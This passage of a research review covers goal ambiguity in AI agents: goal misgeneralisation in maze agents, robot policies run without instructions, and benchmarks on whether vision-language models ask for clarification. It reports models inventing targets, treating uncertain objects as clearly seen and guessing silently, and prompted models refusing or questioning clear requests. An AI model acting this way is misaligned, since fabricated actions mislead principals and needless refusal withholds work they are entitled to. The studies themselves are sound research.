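In a newer experiment, shape usually counted for more than colour. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents to reach an object of a particular colour and shape in a maze. They then offered each agent 276 pairs of objects, ran each pair 100 times, and recorded which object the agent reached first. The preference depended on the shape used in training. Agents trained on a red cross strongly preferred crosses to red objects, but agents trained on a red diamond strongly preferred red objects and had only a weak preference for diamonds.

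Brown and Young summarised this with a model fitted to 298 agents. It describes each object by a list of features, with 1 for each feature it has and 0 for the rest. If an agent starts with no preferences and trains on a goal g, the model gives another object x the value

value(x) = (1/τ) × (xᵀMg) / (gᵀMg).

The diagonal entries of the matrix M measure how strongly training attaches value to each feature, and the other entries measure how training on one feature affects the value of another. The constant τ measures how reliably agents pursue their goals. The fitted strengths were 8.9 for a cross, 4.5 for red, 3.5 for a diamond and 1.6 for black, which was also the colour of the maze walls. For an agent trained on a red cross, the formula gives a blue cross 63% of the red cross's value and a red diamond 29%.

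Earlier training also mattered. Agents trained first on a blue diamond and then on a red cross still went for blue objects and for diamonds. Agents trained on a red diamond and then on a red cross came to value red more, but valued crosses much less than agents trained on the red cross alone. "Go to red things" already worked in the second stage, so training put little pressure on them to learn about crosses. Two agents whose last training examples were the same can therefore pursue different candidates. A principal's new examples could fail to correct an agent if the old, wrong candidate fits them too.

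Brown and Young trained each agent with a single random seed, and Ramanauskas and Şimşek's results suggest that some of the differences between individual agents may be due to chance. The averages over many agents are more reliable, but they may not hold for other network designs, because earlier research had found that image networks of this type favour shape. The two studies also used different networks and different colours, and neither gives a general rule for predicting whether an agent will follow colour or shape.

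### Robots without an instruction

Recent robot studies have created the same kind of ambiguity by removing the instruction. LIBERO, a simulated benchmark for robot arms, has four sets of ten tasks. In one set, LIBERO-Goal, all ten tasks take place in the same scene with the same objects, so the robot might have to put a bowl in a drawer or on the stove. *Altered Thoughts, Altered Actions* (2026) points out that only the instruction determines which task the robot should do. Removing it therefore leaves ten candidate tasks.

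Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Compact Robot Policies Need Fine-Grained Visual Representations*, trained a small robot policy with and without instructions. Its success rate on LIBERO-Goal was 95.8% with them and 9.2% without. They also trained part of the network to name the current task. Without instructions it was right 8.6% of the time, when guessing would give 10%. Chen and colleagues explain the result by writing the policy's behaviour as a mixture:

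p(action | scene) = Σ p(action | scene, task) × p(task | scene).

The sum is over all ten tasks. When they share a scene, each has a probability of about one tenth, and the policy "effectively commits to a random goal". The mixture doesn't include holding back, because every demonstration the policy learned from showed someone doing a task.

Other policies gave similar results. Lian, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *LangForce*, trained a much larger model and found that success fell from 97.4% to 9.8% without instructions. In *Let It Be Simple* (2026), the success rate without language was 8.8%. *Stable Language Guidance for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) replaced every instruction with a phrase such as "do something", and π0, a well-known policy, succeeded 2.2% of the time. Picking a task at random and completing it would have scored well above that, so the vague instruction may have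 stopped π0 from completing any task.

A success rate near 10% could mean that the robot chooses at random, but a robot that put the bowl on the stove every time would also succeed in a tenth of the trials. Lian and colleagues say that their model falls back on whatever was common in its training data, which could mean that it favours some tasks. Whether the choice is random would matter to a principal, since a robot that always makes the same choice is at least predictable.

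### When the scene overrides the instruction

In the other three LIBERO sets, a robot can largely infer the task from the layout, and Lian and colleagues' model succeeded in 86% to 99.6% of trials without any instruction. RoboTwin 2.0 is a benchmark of 50 two-armed tasks that a robot can tell apart by sight. Chen and colleagues' policy did slightly better on it without instructions than with them (78.5% against 75.8% in the standard version).

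Data like these contain an ambiguity of their own, because "do what the instruction says" and "do what this scene usually calls for" lead to the same actions. Lian and colleagues express the problem as an inequality:

I(ℓ; a | v) ≤ H(ℓ | v).

The left side measures how much the instruction ℓ and the action a reveal about each other once the scene v is known. The right side is the uncertainty about the instruction that remains after seeing the scene. If every kitchen with a cabinet comes with the instruction "open the cabinet", the right side is zero and so is the left. A robot could then fit the training data perfectly without using the instruction.

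*Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) tested what happens when the instruction and the scene disagree. Across 21,350 episodes, the policy OpenVLA-OFT followed the instruction when only the instruction identified the task, but ignored it when the layout predicted the task. A robot running such a policy may pick the wrong candidate even after the principal has said which one they want.

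There are several ways to reduce the problem. Lian and colleagues changed the training objective to reward actions that reveal more about the instruction than the scene does. This raised average success in SimplerEnv, a set of simulated scenes unlike those in training, from 55.2% to 66.5%. *When Vision Overrides Language* (2026) strengthens the effect of the instruction while the robot is running, which takes extra computation. *MESA* (2026) is a benchmark that varies the objects and their positions so that the task is hard to infer from the scene. When its developers replaced each instruction with a random one, the strongest policy's success rate dropped substantially. All three approaches assume that the instruction is clear, so they would not help if the principal's own words left several candidates open.

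### Training on the levels where the agent does worst

Developers can also make sure that the agent trains on enough separating cases. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, propose a way to do this when such cases are rare. An agent's regret in a level is the reward it missed out on, compared with the best possible policy. For a policy π in a level θ, the regret is

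G(π; θ) = max V(π′; θ) − V(π; θ),

where V is the expected reward and the maximum is over all policies π′.

Ordinary training maximises the average reward over a fixed mix of levels. Suppose 1% of the levels are separating cases, and an agent that pursues the wrong candidate scores 0 in those and 1 in the rest. Its average is 0.99, so training may stop there. But its regret in the separating cases is 1, the highest possible. Minimax regret training adds an adversary, a second program that looks for the levels where the agent's regret is highest and trains the agent on them. The agent can then reduce its worst regret only by learning the intended goal.

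Abdel Sadek and colleagues proved two results, assuming that training finds a policy within some margin ε of the best possible, with rewards on a scale from 0 to 1. If the share of separating levels is no larger than ε, ordinary training may produce a policy that pursues the wrong candidate everywhere. With minimax regret, the policy falls short of the best possible reward by at most ε in any mix of levels, even one with only separating levels.

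They tested the idea in three maze games. In the first, a mouse looked for cheese that was usually in a corner, and in the second, the cheese was usually on a dish. In the third, the mouse had to collect keys to open chests. Langosco and colleagues had used a similar game, in which agents trained with more chests than keys went on collecting keys they did not need. The share of separating levels ranged from 10% down to 0.001%, and some tests used none. Ordinary training needed about 10% to produce the intended behaviour in the corner and chest games, and about 1% in the dish game. In the corner game, every version of minimax regret training succeeded with 1%, and some with less. The strongest version could edit the levels it had found and had access to the best possible score in each. It was robust in all three games at every share above zero.

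Practical versions would be weaker, because calculating the best possible score is feasible only in simple games like these. The alternative was to use the best score the agent had ever achieved in a level. In the chest game, separating levels had few chests, so the agent rarely achieved a high score by chance and the adversary underestimated its regret. With these estimates, the version that edited levels did worse than ordinary training. In further tests, training that started with no separating levels could succeed only if the adversary's edits could create them.

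Developers may not know what kind of level would separate the candidate goals. Shah and colleagues imagine an AI scheduler, trained before the COVID-19 pandemic, that learns to book restaurants, although its user wanted to meet friends wherever she preferred. To separate the two goals, its developers would have had to think of including a situation in which restaurants were a bad idea.

Minimax regret training also assumes that the reward is correct in the separating levels. In a game, the designer can give points for the cheese and none for the corner. But if a principal has only shown a robot a photograph of a mug, nobody has yet specified the right action in a kitchen where the candidates differ. The method cannot help until someone supplies this missing information. When no separating levels are available before deployment, Abdel Sadek and colleagues point to another approach, in which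 the agent detects that a situation is unfamiliar and asks an expert what to do.

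## Do current language models and robots ask when the referent is unclear?

Current language models and robots usually don't ask unless told to. The agents in the previous section could output only moves, so they had no way to express doubt. Models that write text can ask questions, but in most tests they pick one possible referent and continue. Prompts that encourage asking can make them ask much more often, but some models then also ask about things that were already clear.

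### Instructions a robot should not carry out

Yeke, Temirel and colleagues (2026), in *The Yes-Man Syndrome*, built a benchmark, RoboAbstention, to test vision-language models, which take in pictures and text and write text, as planners for robots. The model gets a photograph of a scene and an instruction, and writes what it would do. Every instruction has a fault from one of eight categories, so the right response is always to abstain, which here includes asking for clarification. The last column gives the combined abstention rate of six models.

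| Category | Example | Instructions | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing referent | "Give me the rubber duck", with no duck in view | 1,250 | 41.3% |
| Subjective intent | "Hand me my favorite drink" | 242 | 25.0% |
| Contradiction | Hand over a block without touching it | 837 | 23.7% |
| Missing capability | "Does the orange smell bad?" | 1,067 | 17.9% |
| Underspecified intent | "Move that over there", with no pointing | 1,246 | 12.0% |
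| False premise | "Turn off the monitor", when it is already off | 957 | 11.6% |
| Physical infeasibility | "Put the keyboard inside the cup" | 50 | 9.3% |
| Ambiguous referent | Move "the wooden block", when there are several | 420 | 2.6% |

To build the benchmark, Yeke and colleagues took 250 images from each of five robotics datasets. Claude Sonnet 4.6 listed the objects in each image, with their colours, sizes, states and positions, and named some everyday objects that were absent and would be surprising in that scene. The researchers then used fixed rules to find problems in these lists, such as two bowls of the same colour or an object too big for a container. A program put the results into 171 sentence templates and kept at most one instruction per category for each image, which left 6,069 instructions. Anyone can trace why an instruction was labelled faulty, but the instruction may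 be fine if Claude overlooked an object.

GPT-5.4 Mini classified each response as an abstention or not. On 200 responses that four people had also labelled, it agreed with their final verdict 97.5% of the time. Under its instructions, "I would first scan the area to locate" the mug counts as abstaining, but a plan to check a cup's temperature and lift it if cool counts as acting. When an object is out of view, looking for it may be the best thing a robot can do, so part of the score depends on whether the model also says what it will do afterwards.

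Gemini 2.5 Flash abstained most often, on 39.0% of the instructions, followed by Claude Sonnet 4.6 (26.4%), Llama 4 Maverick (18.8%), the robotics model Gemini Robotics ER 1.6 Preview (16.5%), GPT-5.4 (12.9%) and Qwen 3.5 27B (9.2%). Much of the spread comes from instructions with missing referents, where the rate ranged from 10.4% for GPT-5.4 to 75.2% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. No model did well on the 420 instructions with ambiguous referents. GPT-5.4 abstained on none of them, and Gemini 2.5 Flash on 25.

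This difference makes some sense, because a model asked for a missing duck has to invent one or report that it cannot find it, whereas any of four wooden blocks fits the request. Yeke and colleagues had GPT-5.4 Mini describe and group the cases in which GPT-5.4 went ahead. In the largest group, 964 of about 5,300 cases, GPT-5.4 picked one plausible target without asking. In another 702, it treated an uncertain object as clearly seen, and in 430 it made up a target.

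Some of the guesses about ambiguous referents would do no harm. One template produces "pick up the red bowl" for a scene with two red bowls, and a principal who wants a bowl may be happy with either. The benchmark's rules check whether several objects fit the description, but not whether the principal would mind which one the robot took. The 2.6% therefore includes both separating cases and cases in which a question would have wasted the principal's time.

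The prompt also favoured action, telling each model to say what it would do to complete the task and to be "concise and action-oriented", and it never mentioned asking. The results show what these models do when a developer has not thought about ambiguity, but they don't measure what the models are capable of.

Neither a bigger model nor more reasoning substantially increased abstention. The three sizes of GPT-5.4 abstained on between 12.5% and 14.2% of the instructions. GPT-5.4 Mini abstained on 14.2% with no reasoning, 14.8% with low effort, 11.6% with medium and 9.8% with high. With high effort, its abstention rate fell from 12.7% to 4.6% on missing referents and from 17.7% to 5.1% on underspecified instructions. Its abstentions on ambiguous referents rose, but only from two cases to seven. Yeke and colleagues suggest that more reasoning may help a model construct a workaround. They varied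 reasoning effort only for GPT-5.4 Mini.

### Questions about pictures

Results are similar in visual question answering, where human answers are available for comparison. For *RAcQUEt*, Testoni, Plank and Fernández (2024) wrote 500 questions about photographs in which several things fit the noun, such as "What color is the bus?" for a street with three buses. They left out photographs in which one candidate stood out. They sorted the answers into three classes. In an explicit answer, the respondent asks which bus is meant or describes several of them. An implicit answer, such as "the bus in the middle is blue", identifies the one bus it describes, so the listener can correct a misunderstanding. A high-risk answer, such as "the bus is red", describes one bus without identifying it.

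Four people answered 25 of the questions, and 91% of their answers were explicit, divided about equally between asking and listing. The best model, GPT-4o, gave explicit answers 43.3% of the time. No model ever asked, so all of the models' explicit answers were lists. More than 79% of the answers from LLaVA and Qwen-VL-Chat were high-risk, against 17.1% for Molmo 7B-D, which usually said which object it was describing. A robot could do the same by saying "I'll bring the mug on the left" before setting off.

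When GPT-4o described only one object, it chose the largest or most central one 77.5% of the time, compared with 44.5% for a random choice. That is a sensible guess for a photograph someone took to show something, but a poor one for a robot's camera view, where the nearest mug looks largest. Another 240 questions used generated images and let a guess follow a social stereotype, and the models' answers overwhelmingly followed the stereotype.

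Testoni and colleagues also asked models to reason step by step. In 69% of cases, GPT-4o mentioned several possible referents in its reasoning, but its final answers rarely did and often assumed there was only one bus. Even Molmo, the best model at this, acknowledged the ambiguity in only 16.1% of its final answers.

GPT-5, a newer model than GPT-4o, did no better on a later test. *AQuA* (Jang and Kim, 2026) sorts 3,600 questions about photographs into four equal groups. In the first, the question is clear. In the second, it contains a word like "this", but only one thing in the picture is prominent enough to be meant. In the third, there are two or three candidates, so the model should give an answer for each. In the fourth, there are so many that the model should ask which one is meant. GPT-5 asked in 0.8% of the fourth group and listed the candidates in 0.3% of the third.

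Jang and Kim then described the four strategies in the prompt. This raised the rate of asking in the fourth group to 4.8% for GPT-5, 30.1% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 46.1% for the open model Qwen2.5-VL-72B. With this prompt, all three still answered at least 94% of the clear questions directly.

Training worked much better than prompting. A version of Qwen2.5-VL with only 3 billion parameters learned from 3,600 further examples of all four kinds, first by imitation and then by reinforcement learning. It asked for clarification in 86.3% of the fourth group and answered 99.6% of the clear questions directly. It also did well on photographs from a different collection. Unlike Gopher's ten worked examples in the previous section, this training set included cases where the model did not need to ask. GPT-5 wrote all of the questions put to the model, using one procedure, so the trained model might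 have more trouble with a principal's own wording.

The right strategy is partly a matter of taste. Jang and Kim asked three people to choose between answering, listing and asking for each of 200 questions. Their choices supported the benchmark's label for 98 of the 100 questions in the first two groups, but for only 64 of the 100 in the last two. With three or four candidates, some people preferred to list them and others to ask. They also disagreed about whether one object was prominent enough to be the obvious choice.

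### Asking too seldom and asking too often

Yeke and colleagues tried to improve two models' scores on RoboAbstention with better prompts, using 1,000 of its instructions. One prompt contained an explicit policy on when to abstain, another contained examples, and a third contained both.

| Prompt | Gemini Robotics ER 1.6 | GPT-5.4 Mini |
|---|---|---|
| Default | 18.2% | 15.4% |
| Policy | 90.8% | 88.3% |
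| Examples | 90.5% | 76.0% |
| Both | 93.6% | 88.6% |

The policy lists nearly the same eight faults as the benchmark, and the examples include one of each, so the models had a description of the test. The prompt with examples also included permission to abstain, so it is hard to tell how much the examples themselves contributed.

The bigger problem is that RoboAbstention contains no instructions that a robot should carry out, so a robot that refused every request would score 100%. The prompts may have helped the models recognise faulty instructions, or may have made them more likely to refuse any instruction. The abstention rate would rise either way. One of the nine examples in the prompt showed a robot carrying out a clear request, but nobody tested whether the models would still carry out such requests.

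Riedler, Antonelli and colleagues (2026), in *AmbiSteer*, found that this can be a serious cost. They tested three vision-language models of about 8 billion parameters on equal numbers of ambiguous and clear questions about images. In one dataset the right response to ambiguity was to ask, and in the other it was to list. Without any prompting, the models almost never asked. The researchers then combined a prompt with activation steering, which changes the numbers inside a network while it is writing. They took the average difference v between the network's activations for a response that handles the ambiguity and for one that commits to a single referent. At each step, they replaced an activation h with

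h′ = h + αv.

A positive α pushes the model towards asking or listing, and a negative α pushes it towards answering directly. With the prompt and a positive α, the models asked or listed for 86.4% of the ambiguous questions, but also for 66.3% of the clear ones.

Riedler and colleagues reduced the second figure by training a simple classifier to predict whether a question was ambiguous and using its prediction to set the sign of α. The models then asked or listed for 73.6% of the ambiguous questions and 17.0% of the clear ones. They handled 77.0% of all questions appropriately, up from 59.0%; a model that never asked would score 50%. In the dataset that called for asking, most of the remaining errors occurred where the classifier was wrong. In the other dataset, the classifier was usually right, but the models often failed to respond as intended. Listing also gave the models more chances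 to make mistakes. A person checked 50 ambiguous questions for each model and found that the model both listed the candidates and described them accurately in only 26 to 31.

*3D Instruction Ambiguity Detection* (Ding, Tang and colleagues, 2026) presents Ambi3D, a benchmark that also includes both ambiguous and clear instructions. Of its 22,081 instructions about 703 scanned rooms, 52.5% are ambiguous. The ambiguity may lie in the object ("the cup", with several cups), in an attribute ("the large chair"), in a direction that depends on where one stands, or in the action ("deal with the cup"). Some of the clear instructions look ambiguous at first, such as "the chair by the window" in a room full of chairs. Three annotators had to agree on whether each instruction was ambiguous, so the benchmark leaves out many of the borderline cases.

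Ding and colleagues asked ten existing models to say whether each instruction was ambiguous. Accuracy ranged from 47.7% to 64.2%, and six of the ten did worse than a program that always answered "ambiguous". LLaVA-NeXT-Video recognised 98% of the clear instructions but only 3% of those with several matching objects. LLaVA-Video made the opposite error, recognising 90% of the instructions with several matching objects but wrongly flagging about four in five clear ones. A test with only ambiguous instructions would not have revealed these false alarms.

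The researchers' own system, AmbiVer, reached 66.2% accuracy without training on the benchmark. It identifies the object mentioned in the instruction, finds possible matches in video frames and merges those that show the same object from different angles. It then gives a vision-language model a picture of each match and a map of the room from above. Without the merging step, accuracy fell to 58.6% because the model mistook several views of one object for several objects. A robot moving round a kitchen has the same problem, and might ask which mug the principal means when there is only one. Ambi3D tests only whether a model can tell that an instruction is ambiguous, so a model could score well and still pick up a mug without asking.

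### When people do not ask either

People working together deal with ambiguity openly less often than the 91% from *RAcQUEt* suggests. *Referential ambiguity and clarification requests* (Madge, Purver and Poesio, 2025) studied 100 dialogues from a building game set in Minecraft. One player, the architect, can see the target structure and gives instructions. The other, the builder, places coloured blocks.

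Players asked for clarification at least once in 77% of the dialogues. Most of their questions were about the task, such as "what color blocks?" or "how should they be oriented". Annotators also marked 16 places where a phrase could refer to more than one thing in the block world, such as "the red end" of a row, but the human builders asked about none of them.

Madge and colleagues then gave language models the same dialogues up to those points. Llama 3.3 70B asked a relevant question in five of the 16 cases, and the other models in at most three. But Madge and colleagues had told the models that they "MUST include a question" if the instruction might be unclear, and had given them a field to put it in. The human builders had no such rule, so the comparison doesn't show that models are naturally more inclined to ask. Sixteen cases are also too few to rank the models.

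The builders had reasons not to ask. Much of the ambiguity elsewhere in the dialogues was harmless. When an architect says "that's perfect", it hardly matters whether "that" is the last block or the whole tower. Builders also tended to act first and then ask "like this?", which lets the architect correct a mistake without explaining everything in advance. This sometimes went wrong, as when an architect referred to "the previous one" and the builder guessed, placed the blocks and had to redo them. A language model at the same point asked which of two readings the architect meant. The study did not measure whether asking would have saved time overall.

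The consequences of a mistake probably explain much of the difference between the two studies. Someone answering a question about a photograph gets one attempt, whereas a misplaced block takes a moment to remove. Ding and colleagues describe a surgeon who asks a robot for "the vial" when the tray holds both a harmless extract and a lethal anaesthetic. If the robot acted before asking "like this?", it might be too late to correct a mistake.

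Developers' guidance also leaves room for guessing. OpenAI's Model Spec (2025), which describes how the company wants its models to behave, tells them to weigh the harm of a wrong assumption against the inconvenience of asking. Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models (2026) says that waiting for a person can waste a lot of time on long tasks. It suggests finding a way to ask while continuing other work, or making choices that are clear and easy to reverse, and it calls for special caution before destructive actions. By these standards, a model that moves one of several wooden blocks without asking which one may be behaving well, even though RoboAbstention counts this as a failure. Tests with prepared pictures and dialogues cannot show how often agents stop to ask in everyday use.

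### When the goal comes as examples

All of these tests state the goal in words, and there is much less evidence about goals given by example. None of these studies shows a model a photograph of the thing to fetch, or a demonstration of the job, and records whether it asks what the principal meant. The nearest substitute is a set of puzzles in which the solver must work out a rule from examples.

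Each puzzle in the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC) shows a few pairs of coloured grids, before and after some change. The solver must find the rule and apply it to a new grid. The designer had one rule in mind, but others may fit the examples. Most studies check only whether the final grid is right. Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025), in *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, also asked models to state the rule, using 480 puzzles from ConceptARC, a simpler set built around ideas such as "inside and outside". They sorted the stated rules into those the designer intended, those that fitted the examples but were unintended, and those that did not fit.

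When OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro solved a puzzle correctly, the rule they stated was unintended or wrong about 27% of the time. The figure was about 19% for Claude Sonnet 4 and 7% for people. In one puzzle, the intended rule was to take the colour in the middle. Claude instead found the colours that appeared least often, put their code numbers in order and took the second smallest, which happened to give the right answer.

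In another puzzle, the examples showed the top and bottom objects disappearing. Gemini's rule was to sort the shapes by size, then by the number that stood for their colour, and remove the first two. This rule fitted every example but gave the wrong answer on the test grid, which was a separating case. A robot that learned a household task this way might throw out the wrong two objects.

The comparison with people is not quite even. The models received the grids as numbers, so they could find patterns in the colour codes that people, who saw pictures, could not. Beger and colleagues also could not classify about 19% of the rules people gave for correct answers. Some of the models' rules contradicted the examples, so they were mistakes rather than alternative candidates. A model may also not have used its stated rule to reach its answer, although the two matched in over 90% of the cases the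 researchers checked.

When o3 received the puzzles as images, its accuracy fell from 75.6% to 29.2%, but it stated the intended rule for 40.0% of them. It often identified the rule but failed to produce the right grid, and a clarification question would not help with that.

Those models date from 2025. In *ConceptARC at Scale*, Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues (2026) tested newer ones, though only models with downloadable weights, which are not the strongest available. They generated 1,600 new puzzles, each with three examples and ten test grids, and checked by hand that the examples pointed to a single rule. They had to correct 6.2% of the puzzles because the examples were ambiguous or the rule was inconsistent, so even people who set out to convey one rule sometimes fail.

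The best model, Qwen3.5-27B, solved at least one of the ten test grids in 93% of the puzzles but all ten in only 23%. It may often settle on a rule close to the intended one, which gives the right answer on some grids but not others. Or it may have the right rule and sometimes misapply it, and accuracy alone is not enough to tell which. A principal who checked the agent's work on only one or two cases could easily miss either problem.

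Mondorf and colleagues trained a small network called VARC on the examples from all the puzzles. With three examples per puzzle, it solved every test grid in 2% of the puzzles, and with 24 examples this rose to 58.3%. Extra examples rule out more wrong rules, but they also give the network more to train on, so reduced ambiguity does not explain the whole gain. Neither study invited the models to ask for another example or to point out that a second rule also fitted.

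## Can the agent infer the referent from how the example was chosen?

The agent can infer the referent to some extent if it knows how the principal chose the example. A photograph of a blue mug fits both "any blue mug" and "any mug", but someone who would accept any mug had more mugs to choose from and was less likely to photograph a blue one. The photograph is therefore better evidence for "any blue mug". This reasoning assumes that the principal picked at random from the mugs they would accept. The agent can infer less if the principal photographed the nearest mug, and may be able to infer more if the principal chose the mug to teach the agent.

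### The size principle

An agent can use Bayes' rule to update its beliefs about the candidates. If X stands for the examples and h for a candidate, the posterior is

p(h | X) = p(X | h) p(h) / Σ p(X | h′) p(h′),

where the sum runs over all the candidates. The prior, p(h), is how probable the candidate was before the principal showed anything. The likelihood, p(X | h), is the probability that the principal would have shown these examples if h were what they meant.

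Xu and Tenenbaum (2007), in *Word Learning as Bayesian Inference*, used a simple likelihood from Tenenbaum's earlier work on learning concepts. Suppose the principal draws each example at random from everything the candidate covers, and may draw the same thing twice. If the candidate covers |h| things, each has a chance of 1/|h|, so n examples have the likelihood

p(X | h) = (1/|h|)ⁿ,

or zero if any of them doesn't fit. Xu and Tenenbaum call this the size principle. A small candidate that fits the examples gains on a large one, and gains more with each new example.

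Suppose the kitchen has 12 mugs, four of them blue, and the principal has photographed one of the blue ones. If the three candidates start with equal priors, the calculation goes like this:

| Candidate | Mugs covered | Likelihood of one photograph | Posterior after one photograph | Posterior after three different blue mugs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| That very mug | 1 | 1 | 75% | 0% |
| Any blue mug | 4 | 1/4 | 18.75% | 96.4% |
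| Any mug | 12 | 1/12 | 6.25% | 3.6% |

The three likelihoods add up to 4/3, and dividing each by that total gives the posterior after one photograph. If three draws show three different blue mugs, "that very mug" is ruled out. The likelihood is (1/4)³ = 1/64 for "any blue mug", which is 27 times the likelihood of (1/12)³ = 1/1,728 for "any mug". The photographs are still consistent with "any mug", but it would be what Xu and Tenenbaum call a suspicious coincidence for someone who didn't care about colour to draw three blue mugs in a row.

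The agent calculates the probability that a particular mug is acceptable by adding the posterior probabilities of all the candidates that include it. After one photograph, the pictured mug is certain to be acceptable, while another blue mug has a 25% chance of being acceptable and a red mug has a 6.25% chance.

Real priors are rarely equal. If people want any mug eight times as often as they want a blue one, the odds in favour of "blue mug" after three photographs fall from 27:1 to 27:8. Some candidates need a prior close to zero. "These three mugs and no others" also fits the photographs, and because it covers only three mugs, its likelihood is 1/27, higher than the 1/64 for "blue mug". Xu and Tenenbaum point out that a learner who gave every possible set the same prior would always settle on exactly the examples it had seen and never generalise. The size principle therefore works only with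 a limited list of sensible candidates, which the agent has to get from somewhere else.

The agent also has to know what to count. If the principal took the picture from the website of a shop with 400 mugs, 100 of them blue, the same formula would give "that very mug" a probability of almost 99%, even though that mug is in a warehouse and the principal has probably used its picture to show a kind of mug.

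### What people infer from one example and from three

Xu and Tenenbaum tested whether people generalise in this way. They told 22 students that a puppet spoke a different language and needed help picking out objects. The students saw one or three photographs labelled with a made-up word, such as "fep", and clicked on the other feps among 24 more photographs. The examples were a single Dalmatian, three Dalmatians, three different dogs or three different animals, and other rounds used vegetables and vehicles. In a later experiment, which replaced the Dalmatians with terriers, 36 children aged three and four answered yes or no to "Is this a fep?" for ten toys. The table shows how often people extended the new word, averaged over animals, vegetables and vehicles.

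| Examples | Adults: other dogs | Adults: other animals | Children: other dogs | Children: other animals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One dog | 76% | 9% | 40% | 17% |
| Three dogs of one breed | 16% | 1% | 6% | 0% |
| Three different dogs | 91% | 4% | 75% | 8% |
| Three different animals | 91% | 87% | 88% | 62% |

Two more Dalmatians rule out none of the meanings that fit the first, so a learner who only eliminated meanings would have no reason to narrow the word's meaning. The adults did narrow it, from 76% to 16%. In the children's experiment, the experimenter named the single toy three times, so the drop from 40% to 6% must have come from the number of different objects rather than from hearing the word more often.

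A robot should likewise count draws rather than photographs. The system that Lee and colleagues built to fetch a person's own cup received about five photographs of it. If a robot treated five photographs of one mug as five independent draws, it would be 99.9% sure that the principal wanted that particular mug. With five photographs from a single draw, it should be only 75% sure.

Xu and Tenenbaum also compared the students' answers with the predictions of a Bayesian model. They estimated the size of each category from how varied its members looked to people. The predictions had a correlation of 0.89 with the adults' answers, which rose to 0.99 when the researchers multiplied the prior of everyday categories such as "dog" by ten, a number they chose to fit the same data. The extra prior did not improve the fit for the children, so adults may have learned from experience that new words usually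 name everyday categories. When the researchers removed the size principle, the model no longer narrowed the meaning after three Dalmatians.

The experiments leave out one candidate, "this exact mug". Participants had to pick out other feps, so they knew that the word did not mean one particular Dalmatian. The results support the size principle as an account of how people choose between "any blue mug" and "any mug", but they don't show how often someone with a photograph of a mug wants that exact mug.

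### When the examples were not drawn from the intended set

Suppose the principal picks up whichever of the 12 mugs is nearest, and then confirms that it would do. The chance of picking up any given mug doesn't depend on what the principal wants, so it cancels out of Bayes' rule, and every candidate that fits gets the same likelihood. One photograph leaves all three candidates at 33.3%, and three different blue mugs leave "any blue mug" and "any mug" at 50% each. A robot that applied the size principle to those three mugs would be 96% sure that the principal wanted a blue mug, with no evidence that colour mattered.

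Xu and Tenenbaum describe a follow-up study that tested whether people take into account who chose the examples. In one condition, the experimenter pointed to three similar objects and called each one a fep. In the other, the experimenter named the first object and asked the learner to find two more, offering children a sticker for getting both right. The children chose objects very like the first, and the experimenter confirmed that these were feps. Learners in both conditions therefore saw much the same three examples. Adults and children applied the word only to that narrow type when the experimenter had chosen all three, but extended it to the broader category when they had chosen two themselves, as the calculation suggests.

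A principal's approval of a robot's suggestion is weaker evidence than an example the principal selects. If a robot holds up three blue mugs and the principal accepts each one, the relative odds of "any blue mug" and "any mug" don't change, because the principal would accept a blue mug in either case. The robot would learn more by holding up a red mug.

Labelled cases often come from this kind of process. Tamkin and colleagues built the AmbiBench benchmark by generating sentences at random, such as "The duck is in the canyon", and labelling each one X or Y according to one of its two features. The size principle does not apply because the choice of sentence did not depend on the intended feature. The learner has to wait for a case that separates the two features, such as an animal in an indoor place.

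In one experiment, Tamkin and colleagues had people and language models label 20 sentences in a row, showing them the right answer after each. They compared both with a Bayesian oracle, a program that guesses until the examples fit only one feature and answers perfectly from then on. The best model, OpenAI's text-davinci-002, did significantly better than the people but well below the oracle. But when an instruction named the feature and came with two examples, people outperformed the models. People scored 100% on all but one of the six tasks, the two largest models trained on human feedback came close, and the other models did poorly.

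Tamkin and colleagues then trained davinci, a model with 175 billion parameters and no training on human feedback, on 272 sets of examples from four of the tasks. Both features varied within each set, so the model had to work out which one mattered. It matched text-davinci-002 on the other two tasks. A control model trained on sets in which only one feature varied did not improve. Training on ambiguous examples seems to have taught the model a general skill, at least for simple sentences with two candidate features. Newer models can solve harder problems of this kind than those in this 2022 study. In the ConceptARC results, however, models from 2025 still sometimes settled on an unintended rule.

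### Showing and doing

A principal who wants to be understood does not choose examples at random. *Showing versus Doing* (Ho, Littman and colleagues, 2016) illustrates this with the concept of even numbers. Three random draws are as likely to give 2, 2, 2 as 2, 18, 202, but a good teacher would choose the second set, because a learner who saw the first would probably think the concept was "the number 2".

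If any blue mug will do, three random draws have a 1/64 chance of showing one particular mug three times, and the same chance of showing three particular mugs in a given order. But a robot that followed the size principle would give "any blue mug" a posterior probability of 1.5% in the first case and 96.4% in the second. A principal who wanted any blue mug and anticipated this would photograph different mugs. Likewise, someone who takes the trouble to photograph one mug from five sides may be trying to show that only that mug will do.

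Ho and colleagues turned this idea into a model of demonstrations with three steps. The first describes someone who is only doing the task:

P_doing(a | s, R) ∝ exp(Q(s, a)/λ).

Here Q(s, a) is the total reward that the person can expect after taking action a in state s, if R is the reward function and they act as well as possible afterwards. The person usually takes the better action, and λ sets how often they don't. Multiplying the probabilities of the separate actions gives the probability of a whole demonstration j. The second step describes an observer who assumes that the person is just doing the task, and applies Bayes' rule:

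P_observing(R | j) ∝ P_doing(j | R) P(R).

The third describes a teacher, who prefers demonstrations that would lead this observer to the right reward function:

P_showing(j | R) ∝ P_observing(R | j)ᵅ.

The exponent α sets how strongly the teacher favors informative demonstrations. When α is zero, the teacher picks a demonstration at random, and as α grows, the teacher becomes more likely to pick the most informative one.

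In the first experiment, Ho and colleagues gave 59 participants a small grid with three possible goals. They paid one group for reaching the goal they were given, and the other according to how well a partner who did not know where the goal was did after watching them. One of the goals was above another. Someone who went right and then up to reach the higher goal would at first seem to be heading for the lower one, so the model predicts that a teacher will go up first. For the two goals where the model predicted a difference, participants who were teaching a partner took the more informative route an average of 1.82 times out of three, compared with 1.05 for the other group. Less informative routes also reached the goal. Some of those teaching the third goal also swerved, which the model had not predicted.

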